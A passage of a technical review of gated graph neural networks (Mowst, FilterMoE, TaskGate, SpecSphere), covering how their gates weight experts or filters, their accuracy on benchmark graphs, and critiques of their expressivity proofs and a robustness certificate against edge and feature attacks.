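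When the GNN is instead better on almost all nodes, the feature-only network keeps only a small set of unusual nodes with misleading neighbours and memorises their labels. As its confidence on them rises, their weight in the GNN's training falls, so a node with a confidence of 0.9 counts a tenth as much as one with a confidence of zero. Overall accuracy rises because the GNN can then fit the remaining nodes better, rather than because of the predictions for the unusual nodes.

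The evidence for this second pattern is a plot of the GNN's internal representations on Flickr. The GNN initially placed some high-confidence nodes next to lower-confidence ones, then moved the lower-confidence nodes towards their true class with further training. The plot fits the explanation but includes only the nodes that moved most. Zeng and colleagues did not check whether removing the same nodes from the GNN's training set would produce the same gain.

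### What the gate adds to a GNN

Mowst can represent anything that either expert can represent alone, because the gate can switch one of them off. If the feature-only network always outputs a uniform guess, its confidence is zero and the GNN makes every prediction. Mowst matches the feature-only network if G is 1 for any nonzero dispersion and the GNN always outputs a uniform guess.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that adding the feature-only network to a graph convolutional network (GCN) lets it separate nodes that no GCN can. A GCN is a standard GNN that mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours before applying any learned weights. For example, a graph might contain two separate pairs of connected nodes, one with features 1 and −1 and the other with 2 and −2. The first layer adds each node's feature to its neighbour's with equal weights, which gives 0 for all four nodes. The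 nodes also have identical positions in the graph, so later layers can't separate them. A GCN of any depth therefore gives the nodes with features 1 and 2 the same output, while the feature-only network can tell them apart.

The general proof uses larger neighbourhoods with the same cancellation. The feature-only network makes a non-uniform prediction for the two nodes that the GCN confuses. For all other nodes its prediction is uniform, so the gate uses the GCN. Noisy neighbours can hide a node's own features in this way, and the gate can avoid the problem by using the feature-only network for such nodes.

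The result is narrow. GraphSAGE, another common GNN, can distinguish 1 from 2 without a gate because it applies separate weights to a node's own features. The gate in the proof is also extremely sensitive, since a probability of 0.5001 counts as full confidence and removes the GCN from the decision. Training a smoother G should avoid this, but the proof does not cover such gates.

### Accuracy on six graphs

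Zeng and colleagues tested Mowst on six graphs with about 42,000 to 2.4 million nodes. Three are homophilous (Flickr, ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, a network of products that customers buy together) and three are heterophilous (Penn94, pokec and twitch-gamer, a network of streaming accounts). In each comparison, the GNN inside Mowst had the same width and number of layers as the GNN tested alone.

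They also compared Mowst with an ordinary learned gate, GraphMoE. *Graph Mixture of Experts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) puts a top-k gate in every layer of a GNN. The gate scores the experts from a node's current representation and adds noise of a learned size. Some experts collect information from immediate neighbours and others from nodes two steps away. Experts that the gate picks early improve faster, which leads the gate to pick them even more often, so the training loss penalises uneven use.

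The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with a GCN as the underlying GNN. For Mowst, it shows the better of the two variants on each graph.

| Graph | Feature-only network | GCN | GraphMoE | Mowst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 46.93 | 53.86 | 53.03 | 54.62 |
| ogbn-products | 61.06 | 75.64 | 73.90 | 76.49 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 55.50 | 71.74 | 71.88 | 72.52 |
| Penn94 | 73.61 | 82.17 | 81.61 | 83.19 |
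| pokec | 62.37 | 76.01 | 76.99 | 77.28 |
| twitch-gamer | 60.92 | 62.42 | 62.76 | 63.74 |

Mowst beat the GCN by 0.8 to 1.3 points on every graph, although its added expert was much less accurate than the GCN on most of them. GraphMoE did worse than the GCN on three of the six graphs. *Discriminative Mixture-of-Experts on Graphs with Reliable Expert Fusion* reports that learned graph gates tend to collapse onto a few experts and assign most nodes with little certainty, and that this uncertainty is associated with worse performance.

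Zeng and colleagues attribute their advantage over GraphMoE to their simpler gate, but the two systems also have different experts. All of GraphMoE's experts use neighbours, so its gate cannot select a prediction made without them. A fairer test would keep the feature-only network and the GNN and change only the gate. An appendix describes such a gate, which takes the node's raw features as input instead of the dispersion, but gives no results for it.

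The largest gain in the experiments is misleading. On pokec, adding the feature-only network to a GNN called GIN raised accuracy by 22.74 points, from 53.37% to 76.11%. But pokec has only two classes, and the feature-only network alone reached 62.37%, so the GIN baseline had largely failed to learn. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge its "poor convergence". Adding skip connections, which carry a node's own representation past each neighbour-averaging step, fixed most of the problem. GIN alone then reached 76.29%, slightly above the 76.11% for Mowst with the original GIN. Adding the feature-only network to this version raised accuracy to 79.70%, a gain of 3.41 points.

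Mowst needs less computation than skip connections, which add work at every neighbour the GNN processes. If each step outward reaches ten new nodes per node, a three-layer GCN computes 111 + 11 + 1 = 123 node updates to classify one node. Skip connections double this to the equivalent of 246 updates. Mowst's feature-only network and learned confidence function together add the equivalent of only six updates, because they run only on the target node.

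Some of the smaller gains may come from tuning. For the homophilous graphs, Zeng and colleagues searched 15 combinations of learning rate and dropout (a method that reduces overfitting) for the GCN, but up to 225 for Mowst, whose gate has its own settings. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned only standard settings such as dropout, depth and skip connections, and raised the GCN's accuracy by 1.3 to 4.3 points over published figures on eight smaller homophilous graphs. Mowst still improved H₂GCN, a stronger GNN designed for heterophilous graphs, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on the three heterophilous graphs.

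The choice of weak expert matters too. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (2025) groups Mowst with methods that try to make experts more diverse, and Mowst's results support that aim. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the feature-only network with a shallower GCN, the mixture did worse than Mowst on all six graphs, and on ogbn-products it scored 1.2 points below the GCN alone. A mixture of two GCNs of equal depth did even worse in the two cases the researchers plotted, and its accuracy on Penn94 collapsed during training.

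### What can move the gate

Because the feature-only network ignores edges, changing them after training cannot move the gate. When Mowst* blends the two predictions, an edge change that moves the GNN's prediction from r to r′ therefore changes the output by exactly

(1 − C)(r′ − r).

The gate itself contributes no error, but it cannot detect that the GNN has become unreliable, so it never shifts weight away from the GNN. Changes to the neighbours' features have the same effect, since only the GNN uses them.

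Changing the node's own features can affect both the feature-only prediction and the gate. The following examples use two classes and C = (2p − 1)², and show the probability of the true class.

| Node and disturbance | Feature-only | GNN | Confidence | Blended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive node, none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Decisive node, edges changed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
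| Hesitant node, none | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Hesitant node, edges changed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Hesitant node, own features changed | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The decisive node is still classified correctly after the edge change because the gate gives the GNN only 36% of the weight. In the original Mowst, which picks one expert at random, the same node would be misclassified in 36% of runs. The hesitant node is misclassified because its prediction depends almost entirely on the GNN, which is wrong after the edge change.

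In the last row, the gate turns a mostly harmless error into a wrong answer. If the feature-only network's confidence had stayed at 0.04, the output would have been 0.77 and the prediction still correct. Instead, the network's confidence in the wrong class rose, and its prediction dominated the output. The example keeps the GNN's prediction fixed to isolate this effect, but that prediction would probably change too, because the GNN also reads the node's features.

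An attacker could combine feature and edge changes. Changing the decisive node's features until the feature-only network outputs 50–50 would reduce the confidence to zero. The edge change that previously left the output at 0.61 would then lower it to 0.10.

Mowst* gives each expert a single weight, so when both experts favour the same class, the gate cannot change the prediction. *Mixture of Message Passing Experts with Routing Entropy Regularization for Node Classification* (2025) lists coarse gating among the limits of Mowst and similar systems, but finer weights would no longer guarantee this.

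The gate's immunity to edge changes has two limits. If a node's features include something computed from its edges, such as its number of neighbours, changing the edges can affect the gate. And if the edges are already noisy during training, the GNN's higher loss can make the feature-only network more confident, though this adjustment stops when training ends.

Zeng and colleagues do not test Mowst with altered edges, corrupted features or shifted data. An appendix on "failure cases" covers only mistakes during training, when the feature-only network is confident but wrong and the GNN is right, or when the feature-only network is right but not confident and the GNN is wrong. They argue that training can fix both by pushing the wrong predictions towards a uniform guess and lowering the dispersion needed for high confidence. This fix needs the true labels to identify the wrong predictions,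 so it cannot be applied to a new node whose features have changed. Making the gate rely on the feature-only network more readily could also make a confident mistake on such a node more harmful.

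## Gates that choose a graph filter for each node and feature channel

Mowst's gate sets how much a node's prediction depends on its neighbours. Other gates choose a graph filter for each node, which determines how the model uses the neighbours' features.

A graph filter recomputes each node's value from its own value and those of nearby nodes. A low-pass filter makes the values of connected nodes more alike, while a high-pass filter emphasises how a node differs from its neighbours. If two connected nodes have values 3 and 1, averaging each node with its neighbour gives 2 and 2, while taking half of each node's difference from its neighbour gives 1 and −1. The two results add up to the original values, so the filters split those values into a shared part and a contrasting part.

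Larger graphs have many such parts, from patterns that barely change along the edges (low frequencies) to patterns that flip sign at almost every edge (high frequencies). A filter multiplies each pattern by a number, and these numbers are its response. In the example, averaging has a response of 1 for the shared part and 0 for the contrasting part.

According to *Modeling Heterophily in Multiplex Graphs* (2026), low-pass filters intuitively capture homophilic relations and high-pass filters capture heterophilic ones. A graph with both kinds of relation may need both filters. In the earlier two-class example, a homophilic and a heterophilic node of the same class had neighbour averages of 0.6 and −0.6. Flipping the sign only for heterophilic nodes gives both nodes a value of 0.6, so one classifier works for every node.

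Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Node-wise Filtering in Graph Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this for random graphs that mix homophilic and heterophilic nodes. A linear classifier that works well on the smoothed features of the homophilic nodes can have a large loss on the heterophilic ones. With a separate filter for each kind of node, a linear classifier can almost certainly separate the classes if the graph is large and has many features. The proof assumes every node gets the right filter, but a real gate has to infer which filter is right.

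The gate in Node-MoE compares a node's features with those of nodes one and two steps away, because a large difference suggests heterophily. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, the gate gave the high-pass filter less weight for more homophilic nodes. Node-MoE beat ChebNetII, a GNN that learns one filter for all nodes, by 2.5 points on Chameleon and 5.2 on Squirrel, another Wikipedia graph.

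Those gains are hard to trust. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) reports that more than half the nodes in each graph are duplicates, with the same neighbours and target value as other nodes. A model can therefore label many test nodes by matching them to training nodes. Yue and Zhang rebuilt Node-MoE from its published description and tested it on four newer heterophilic graphs. It scored within 0.7 points of ChebNetII on each, though their version may be weaker than the original.

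### Which nodes and channels share a filter

Each position in a node's list of features is a channel. A filter can vary by node, by channel, by both or by neither. Yue and Zhang compare these options in pre-propagation GNNs, which combine neighbours' features once, before training, and store the results. If S averages features over neighbours, the model stores the original features X along with SX, S²X and so on. It then learns weights for combining them, and these weights define a filter.

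| Filter varies by | Example | How it combines the stored features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | SGC | Uses the features after a fixed number of averaging steps |
| Channel | SIGN | Learns combinations for each channel and applies them to all nodes |
| Node | HOGA | Uses attention to weight the steps for each node, with largely the same weights for all channels |
| Both | FilterMoE | Mixes a small bank of filters for each node and channel |

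On eight small and medium-sized graphs, HOGA did better than SIGN on the homophilic graphs and worse on the heterophilic ones, although HOGA's attention mechanism is more complex. Yue and Zhang conclude that the two methods offer different kinds of flexibility, and they designed FilterMoE to combine them. A filter can also vary by edge. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes FAGCN, which gives each edge a weight between −1 and 1, so a node can add one neighbour's features and subtract another's.

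### How FilterMoE mixes its filters

FilterMoE builds its filters from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that begins T₀(λ) = 1, T₁(λ) = λ and T₂(λ) = 2λ² − 1. Here λ is the frequency, rescaled to run from −1 for the smoothest pattern to 1. Filter m has the response

g_m(λ) = α_{m,0}T₀(λ) + α_{m,1}T₁(λ) + … + α_{m,K}T_K(λ),

where training sets the coefficients α. Each higher degree brings in nodes one step further away. The models that Yue and Zhang selected had between 4 and 12 filters, with K between 5 and 15.

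The gate produces a three-dimensional array, or tensor, G. The entry G_{i,m,f} is the weight of filter m for node i and channel f. For each node and channel, the weights are never negative and add up to one. Mixing the filters' outputs with these weights is the same as applying a single effective filter with coefficients

β_{i,f} = G_{i,1,f}·α₁ + … + G_{i,M,f}·α_M,

where M is the number of filters and α_m is the list of coefficients of filter m.

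In the two-node example, the low-pass filter is 0.5 − 0.5λ and the high-pass filter is 0.5 + 0.5λ. For the node with value 3, they output 2 and 1. If the gate gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined output is 0.8·2 + 0.2·1 = 1.8. The effective filter is 0.5 − 0.3λ, which keeps 80% of the shared part and 20% of the contrasting part. The gate could reverse the weights for another channel of the same node.

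The effective response at any frequency lies between the lowest and highest responses in the bank. If every filter suppresses high frequencies, no setting of the gate can bring them back, so the filters need to differ. FilterMoE therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

L_div = (1/(M(M − 1)))·Σ Γ_{mn}², summed over all pairs with m ≠ n.

Γ_{mn} measures the similarity between the responses of filters m and n, with more weight on frequencies that are common in the graph. It is 1 for identical responses and 0 for responses that don't overlap. Because the penalty squares Γ, it also treats a filter and its negative as duplicates. Yet Han and colleagues use such a pair as their example of useful filters, with one adding the neighbours' features for homophilic nodes and the other subtracting them for heterophilic nodes.

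Removing the penalty had little effect, changing the score by at most 0.51 points on the eight smaller graphs. A separate penalty that keeps the responses smooth had a larger effect, of up to 1.5 points.

### Why a shared bank helps

A separate filter for each pair of node and channel would require far too many coefficients to learn reliably. On pokec, the Slovak social network, FilterMoE uses 256 channels for each of 1.6 million nodes, which makes 418 million pairs. At 11 coefficients per filter, separate filters would need 4.6 billion coefficients. FilterMoE instead uses a bank of 11 filters for pokec, with 121 coefficients in total, and the gate picks one filter for each pair. Many nodes and channels train each filter, so a few noisy nodes have little influence on its shape.

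The experimental evidence for this explanation is indirect. Yue and Zhang gave HOGA as many attention heads as channels, which lets its weights vary by channel as well as by node, and found no consistent improvement. They did not test a network that predicts free coefficients for the same Chebyshev polynomials.

### Results on eleven graphs

FilterMoE beat the pre-propagation GNNs SIGN, HOGA and GAMLP on nine of eleven graphs. Its average lead over the strongest of the three on each graph was 1.53 points. It also scored highest of all the models tested on the three largest graphs, which have 1.6 million to 111 million nodes. On smaller graphs, GNNs that combine neighbours' features during training often did better. On Roman-empire, which links the words of a Wikipedia article, one such model reached 88.75% accuracy, compared with 82.79% for FilterMoE.

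Part of the lead comes from the Chebyshev polynomials rather than the gate. Yue and Zhang also gave the three competitors the same polynomials on the eight smaller graphs. If each competitor uses whichever stored features work better for it, FilterMoE's average lead on those graphs falls from 1.68 to 0.56 points.

They then kept the filter bank and changed the gate. The table shows accuracy for the first two of the four heterophilic graphs and ROC-AUC for the other two. ROC-AUC is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a random positive node above a random negative one.

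| Graph | Channel-only gate | Node-only gate | Direct joint gate | Two-stage joint gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 73.53 | 74.67 | 82.62 | 73.74 |
| Amazon-ratings | 51.94 | 52.13 | 53.55 | 52.74 |
| Minesweeper | 89.97 | 90.84 | 92.29 | 89.86 |
| Tolokers | 84.07 | 84.20 | 85.06 | 82.23 |

The node-only gate beat the channel-only gate on all eight graphs, though by less than 0.2 points on five. The direct joint gate computes a separate score for every filter and channel from the filters' outputs at a node. The two-stage gate scores the filters for the node as a whole, then adjusts the scores for each channel. Both let the filter vary by node and channel, but on Roman-empire the direct gate scored about 8 points above the node-only gate, while the two-stage gate scored about 1 point below it. This flexibility alone therefore can't explain the direct gate's gain. SIGN, which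 has no gate, also scored well above the node-only gate on Roman-empire, at 80.01%, possibly because it passes the features from every step to its final network, while FilterMoE first mixes them into one value per channel.

A flexible gate also needs a training signal that favours the right filters. Li, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Why Node-wise Gates Fail Without Labels*, trained a gate without labels to mix low-pass and high-pass outputs. Part of their training loss pushes the representations of different nodes apart. High-pass outputs are already more spread out, so the gate gave them too much weight. On Pubmed, a citation network, the average low-pass weight was 0.57, while the labels favoured 0.79. The gate reached 85.19% accuracy, compared with 86.68% for a single weight shared by all nodes.

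Li and colleagues found better weights by using the true labels to choose each node's weight, which raised accuracy on Pubmed to 88.04%. Shuffling those weights among the nodes cut accuracy to 85.75%, so the benefit came from giving each node the right weight.

### A gate with six parameters

Lavorini, Bacciu and Bigi (2026), in *Potential Games for Self-Neighborhood Channel Mixing in Graph Neural Networks*, tested a much simpler gate, TaskGate, trained with labels. Each layer computes a vector a from the node's own representation and a vector b from its neighbours' representations, then outputs

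α·a + (1 − α)·b.

TaskGate sets α for each node from five quantities: the logarithm of its degree, the lengths of a and b, and the distance and cosine similarity between a and b. It standardises these over the graph and applies a sigmoid to their weighted sum plus a constant, using six parameters per layer. All channels share the same α, so the filter varies only by node.

The comparison model uses the same layers but fixes α at one half. The table gives average scores over ten splits of each graph, and the correlations of α with degree and with homophily. The score for Questions, a graph of users of a question-and-answer site, is ROC-AUC.

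| Graph | Fixed mixture | TaskGate | Correlation with degree | Correlation with homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 87.3 | 89.2 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Amazon-ratings | 53.8 | 54.0 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| Minesweeper | 95.4 | 95.4 | −0.24 | 0.38 |
| Questions | 75.2 | 77.0 | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Tolokers | 84.1 | 85.1 | −0.67 | 0.15 |

The gains on Roman-empire, Questions and Tolokers persisted when Lavorini and colleagues trained the models five times per split. But with the longer training and tuned settings that Luo, Shi and Wu published for standard GNNs, the gain on Questions shrank to 0.2 points, while the gain on Roman-empire was still 1.4 points.

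Learning a separate α for each node, instead of a shared rule, rarely beat the fixed mixture. A gate with frozen random weights did better, achieving about half of TaskGate's gain on the three graphs where TaskGate helped. The rest of the network can adapt to an arbitrary gate during training, much as experts in small language models did with hash routing.

A gate that used only node degree scored within 0.6 points of TaskGate on all five graphs. So did the fixed rule α = 1/(1 + √d), which has no learned parameters and where d is the degree. Giving the fixed-mixture model the degree as an extra feature did not recover the full gain on Roman-empire, so the benefit there comes from changing the mixture. But anyone who can change a graph's edges can manipulate a signal based on degree. Under the fixed rule, raising a node's degree from 4 to 9 lowers the weight on its own representation from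 0.33 to 0.25. Lavorini and colleagues did not test altered edges.

### When a gate follows homophily and gains nothing

Neither degree nor homophily alone explains where TaskGate helps. Its weights fall with degree equally strongly on Amazon-ratings and Minesweeper, but it gains almost nothing on either. On Roman-empire, where it gains most, the overall correlation between its weights and degree is close to zero because opposite trends in different layers cancel out. Nodes with many neighbours keep more of their own representation in the early and middle layers, and much less in the last four.

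The link with homophily is strongest on Minesweeper, where, surprisingly, nodes rely less on their neighbours when more of those neighbours share their label. The way the graph was built may explain this. It is a grid of 10,000 cells in which a random 20% are mines, and the model has to find them. Half the cells show how many of their neighbours are mines. A safe cell away from the edge with c neighbouring mines has a homophily of 1 − c/8, so for most cells the mine count determines homophily. TaskGate's inputs come from representations built on these counts, so its weights may follow the counts rather than homophily. The fixed-mixture model also has the counts, which could be why the gate adds nothing.

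Learning one α per layer, shared by all nodes, raised the Minesweeper score by 0.8 points to 96.2. This adds no expressivity over the fixed mixture, because the learned transformations that produce a and b can absorb a constant α. The improvement must therefore come from easier training, and it is almost as large as TaskGate's gain on Tolokers.

A gate can thus track a sensible signal without improving accuracy. Han and colleagues found that on Chameleon, Node-MoE's gate gives the high-pass filter less weight as homophily rises, which shows that the gate distinguishes between kinds of node. Only a comparison with a fixed mixture of the same filters can show whether this improves accuracy.

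## A gate that reads each branch's sensitivity to attack

If an attacker changes the edges around a node, Mowst's gate has no signal that its GNN has become unreliable. The gate in SpecSphere, another GNN with two branches, checks for fragility using the size of the loss gradients with respect to the edges or features. Choi and Kim (2025) introduced the model in *SpecSphere* with a gate that read only the branches' outputs, and Choi and colleagues added the gradient signal in an August 2025 revision.

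### Two branches trained against attacks

The spectral branch applies Chebyshev filters of the kind used in FilterMoE. The spatial branch averages a node's neighbours with attention weights, which it derives from the nodes' features. Each branch outputs a list of numbers for every node, called an embedding. The gate combines the embeddings z_spec and z_spat entry by entry:

z = α·z_spec + (1 − α)·z_spat.

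In the original version, a small network takes both embeddings and a sigmoid turns its outputs into the weights α, one for each entry. The revised gate also takes the gradient sizes as input. Choi and Kim also describe an alternative without a gate, in which a small network computes the class scores directly from both embeddings. This can combine the branches in more ways, because a gate with one weight per node can only produce points on the line between the two embeddings.

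Both versions use adversarial training, which means training on altered copies of the graph as well as the original. In the original version, the loss is

clean loss + λ_adv·(loss on the worst altered graph) + λ_cons·Σ‖z_spec − z_spat‖²,

where λ_adv and λ_cons are adjustable weights and the sum runs over unlabelled nodes. Checking every attack within the budget would take too long, so training uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss responds to each edge and feature, takes a small step that raises the loss, and trims the changes to fit the budget. In the experiments, the budget was 10% of the edges and a shift of ε = 0.1 per feature.

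In the revision, the spectral branch trains against edge changes and the spatial branch against feature changes. The gate could then favour whichever branch copes better with a given attack. However, both branches use both edges and features, so either kind of attack can affect both.

The last term of the loss penalises branch disagreement, which limits both the harm from a wrong gate weight and the gain from a right one. To balance these effects, Choi and Kim varied the term's weight, λ_cons, and measured accuracy with 20% of the edges removed at random. The best value was 0.01 on Cora, a homophilic citation network, and 0.1 on Chameleon, which is heterophilic. They report that values of 1 or more made it harder for the model to adapt how it combines the branches.

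### What a gradient measures without a label

The classification loss depends only on labelled nodes, and Cora has just 140 of them for training among 2,708 nodes. Suppose there are two classes, and a branch gives a labelled node's true class a probability p. Let h = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds, which are positive when the prediction is correct. The size of the loss gradient with respect to a feature x is

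(1 − p)·|dh/dx|.

The slope |dh/dx| is the sensitivity the gate needs, but the factor 1 − p in the gradient can hide it. Suppose node A has p = 0.99 and a slope of 10, while node B has p = 0.8 and a slope of 1. Their gradients are 0.1 and 0.2, so B looks more fragile. But if the slopes stay constant, a change of 0.46 in the feature is enough to flip A's class, while flipping B's takes a change of 1.39.

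The factor 1 − p also shows whether the branch is right. If one branch gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the factors are 0.05 and 0.95. During training, a gate could learn to pick the branch with the smaller gradient, which would often be correct. This shortcut fails on a new node because the loss does not include the node's true label.

An unlabelled node can affect the loss only through its influence on labelled nodes, so its gradient measures how much it matters to their predictions, rather than how easily its own prediction could change. In Choi and Kim's experiments, the spatial branch had two layers, so information travelled at most two steps. If a node is more than two steps from every labelled node, its feature gradient in this branch is exactly zero, even if its own prediction is fragile. A stable node next to several poorly classified labelled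 nodes could have a large gradient.

A better signal would be the gap between the node's two highest class scores, divided by the gradient of that gap. This ratio estimates how large a change would flip the prediction, and it needs no label. In the two-class example, it is 4.6/10 = 0.46 for A and 1.39/1 = 1.39 for B, which ranks them correctly. An attacker could try to manipulate the estimate, and it can also fail when the gradient changes quickly.

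### What the gate lets the model represent

Choi and colleagues prove that a gate that varies by node strictly enlarges the set of functions the model can represent. Their proof uses a two-node counterexample. For example, suppose the spectral branch outputs 1 for the first node and 0 for the second, the spatial branch outputs 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 for both. A gate can pick the spectral branch for the first node and the spatial branch for the second. A fixed average with weight w outputs w and 1 − w, which cannot both be 1.

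The argument is correct when the branch outputs are fixed. But training also changes the branches, and either one might learn to output 1 for both nodes. The counterexample does not rule out every setting of the branches' parameters, so it does not show that the gate enlarges what the whole model can represent.

In the original version, Choi and Kim argue that the gate can adapt to any level of homophily. Like Mowst's gate, it can switch off either branch, so the model can match the other one. For graphs between the extremes, they appeal to continuity. However, if the gate moves smoothly from one branch to the other, continuity guarantees only that the error passes through every value between the two branches' errors, not that it reaches the lowest achievable value. Their error bound is also uninformative for fully heterophilic graphs. It is proportional to 1 − H, where H is the share of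 edges joining nodes with the same label, so at H = 0 it is a constant that even random guessing can satisfy.

#### The Weisfeiler–Lehman test

Both versions also include a proof that SpecSphere is more expressive than the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Lehman (1-WL) test, a standard method for telling graphs apart. The test starts by giving every node the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, their structures differ.

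The test can miss real differences between graphs. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours. All the nodes therefore share the same colour in every round, so the test cannot tell the graphs apart. Standard GNNs that collect information from neighbours have the same limit when all nodes start with the same features.

To get past this limit, the proof gives each node a unique feature that acts as an ID. It also sets the gate to 1, so the spectral branch alone produces the output and the gate contributes nothing to the result.

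Adding identities also makes the comparison unfair. If the hexagon's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order, and the triangles contain nodes 1–3 and 4–6, then node 1 has neighbours 2 and 6 in the hexagon but 2 and 3 in the triangles. One step of averaging neighbours' features reveals this difference, so an ordinary GNN with the same identities would also separate the graphs.

The proof compares outputs node by node, so it would also separate two copies of the same hexagon that are numbered differently. If the second copy places node 1 between nodes 2 and 3, node 1's output changes although the shape is the same. Node identities can help reveal real structural differences, for example by letting a model count triangles, but the final comparison must ignore the numbering.

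An even more basic problem with the original proof is that it assumes the two graphs have only the frequencies 0 and 2, the lowest and highest possible. A connected graph has as many frequencies as nodes, counting repeats, and 0 occurs exactly once and 2 at most once. Each connected part of the two graphs therefore has at most two nodes, so both graphs consist of separate pairs and perhaps some isolated nodes. If they have the same frequencies, they have the same number of pairs, and since both have ten nodes, they are the same graph with different numbering.

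Choi and Kim also make the broader claim that a spectral filter followed by a small network can approximate any continuous function that doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. If this were true, the model would not need a spatial branch or a gate, but the hexagon and the triangles are a counterexample. When all nodes have the same feature, any filter gives the same value to every node in both graphs. The number of triangles at each node is 0 in the hexagon and 1 in the triangles, so no small network applied to those values can compute it for both graphs.

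A spectral branch's ability to distinguish nodes depends heavily on the graph and its features. *AdaSpec* (Liu and Wang, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of nodes a spectral GNN can tell apart, based on how many distinct frequencies the graph has and how many of them appear in the node features. However, greater expressivity does not guarantee better predictions. *DeloopSGNN* (2026) reports that spectral GNNs often do worse than spatial ones in practice, despite theoretical reasons to expect the opposite.

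### A certificate that leaves out the disagreement

A robustness certificate guarantees that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang point out that almost all certified defences for graphs cover only one type of change, although a real attacker could combine several. SpecSphere's certificate is meant to cover edge and feature changes together. It bounds how far an attack could move the model's class scores and guarantees the prediction if this bound is smaller than the gap between the top two scores.

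The gate's contribution to this movement is the change in its weight multiplied by the disagreement between the two branches on the unaltered graph. In the revision, however, Choi and colleagues bound this disagreement by the size of the attack. Their bound is zero when there is no attack, which would mean that the two branches always agree on unaltered graphs.

The error can produce a false guarantee. Suppose the sign of a single score determines the class, and the spectral and spatial branches output 2 and −1. With a gate weight of 0.5, the score is 0.5. An attack moves each branch by 0.1 and the gate weight by 0.2:

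| | Spectral branch | Spatial branch | Gate weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the attack | 1.9 | −1.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The score falls by 0.7 and the predicted class flips. The branches account for 0.1 of the fall, and the gate for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The formula in the revision gives a limit of (1 + 0.2)·(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.24. This is below the margin of 0.5, so the certificate would wrongly guarantee the prediction.

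This particular mistake has a simple fix. The branch outputs on the unaltered graph are known, so the certificate can use the actual disagreement at each node. If the branches can move by at most r_spec and r_spat, and the gate weight by at most r_gate, then the score can move by at most

max(r_spec, r_spat) + r_gate·|z_spec − z_spat|.

In the example this gives 0.1 + 0.2·3 = 0.7, exactly the change that occurred.

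The fix still requires a correct limit on the gate's movement, which the revision does not provide. Its limit covers changes in the embeddings but leaves out changes in the gradient signals, which can be much larger. If a network has kinks, a small change to the input does not guarantee a small change in the gradient signal. For example, when x moves from just below zero to just above it, the value of max(0, x) barely changes, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If the gate weight is σ(4s), where s is the slope, the weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.98. With a disagreement of 3 between the branches, that moves the output by about 1.4.

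The proof also drops terms that grow with the square of the attack's size. This is a reasonable approximation when the size is much less than 1, but the proof measures an attack on m edges as √(2m), which is 1.4 for one edge and 4.5 for ten. The squared terms can therefore be larger than the terms it keeps. Even for tiny attacks, a guarantee has to include every term that could add to the change.

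#### The original certificate

The original version handles the disagreement correctly. Choi and Kim limit it to B_spec + B_spat, where B_spec and B_spat are upper bounds on the size of the branches' outputs. The resulting limit on the change in any class score is

(1 + L)·[(B_spec + B_spat)·√(2m) + (b_spec + b_spat)·ε],

where b_spec and b_spat limit the branches' sensitivity to feature changes, and L accounts for the gate.

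This formula is too loose to guarantee any prediction against even one edge change. If B_spec = 7 and B_spat = 1, every class score lies between −7 and 7 because the gate averages the branch outputs, so two scores can differ by at most 14. For one changed edge, the formula allows each score to move by at least 8·√2 ≈ 11.3. If the winning score falls and another rises by that amount, they can close a gap of 22.6, which is more than the maximum of 14.

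Choi and Kim compare the limit with the margin itself, without allowing for the two scores moving in opposite directions. That makes the test easier to pass, but with two changed edges the limit is at least 16, which still exceeds the largest possible gap. The same problem arises for any values of B_spec and B_spat, because the limit depends on their sum and the largest gap depends only on the larger one.

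The limits on the individual branches are also incomplete. For feature changes, the proof treats the spatial branch's attention weights as fixed, although the branch computes them from the features. As with the gate, this leaves out the effect of changing the weights. Suppose a node has two neighbours with values 5 and −5. Moving the attention weights from 50–50 to 60–40 changes the neighbour average from 0 to 1, even if the values barely change.

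The spectral limit can fail at nodes with many neighbours. One example is a simple filter that adds up neighbours' features, applied to a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other connections. The standard scaling divides each neighbour's feature by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, which here is √(100·1) = 10. Raising every feature by ε therefore raises the hub's output by 100·ε/10 = 10ε, but the limit in the proof is only 3ε for this filter.

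Choi and Kim do not report how many nodes they could certify on real graphs. They prove that the loss under the worst attack is at least as high as the loss without an attack, and call this an adversarial training guarantee. But this inequality holds for every model, robust or not, because the attacker can choose to leave the graph unchanged.

### Accuracy under attack

SpecSphere could be robust in practice even if its certificate fails. Choi and Kim tested it with several pairs of GNNs as branches. One pair was a GCN, which they count as spectral, and a graph attention network (GAT), which is spatial. They compared the combination with each branch alone under three kinds of damage: removing 20% of the edges at random, changing 5% of the edges with an attack called Metattack, and shifting features by up to 0.1 with PGD. The table shows accuracy on Cora in percent.

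| Model | Undamaged | Random removal | Metattack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 69.5 | 56.3 | 72.8 |
| GAT | 83.0 | 70.9 | 58.2 | 74.2 |
| SpecSphere | 83.5 | 72.0 | 61.4 | 75.6 |
| GCN with adversarial training | 80.1 | 78.5 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
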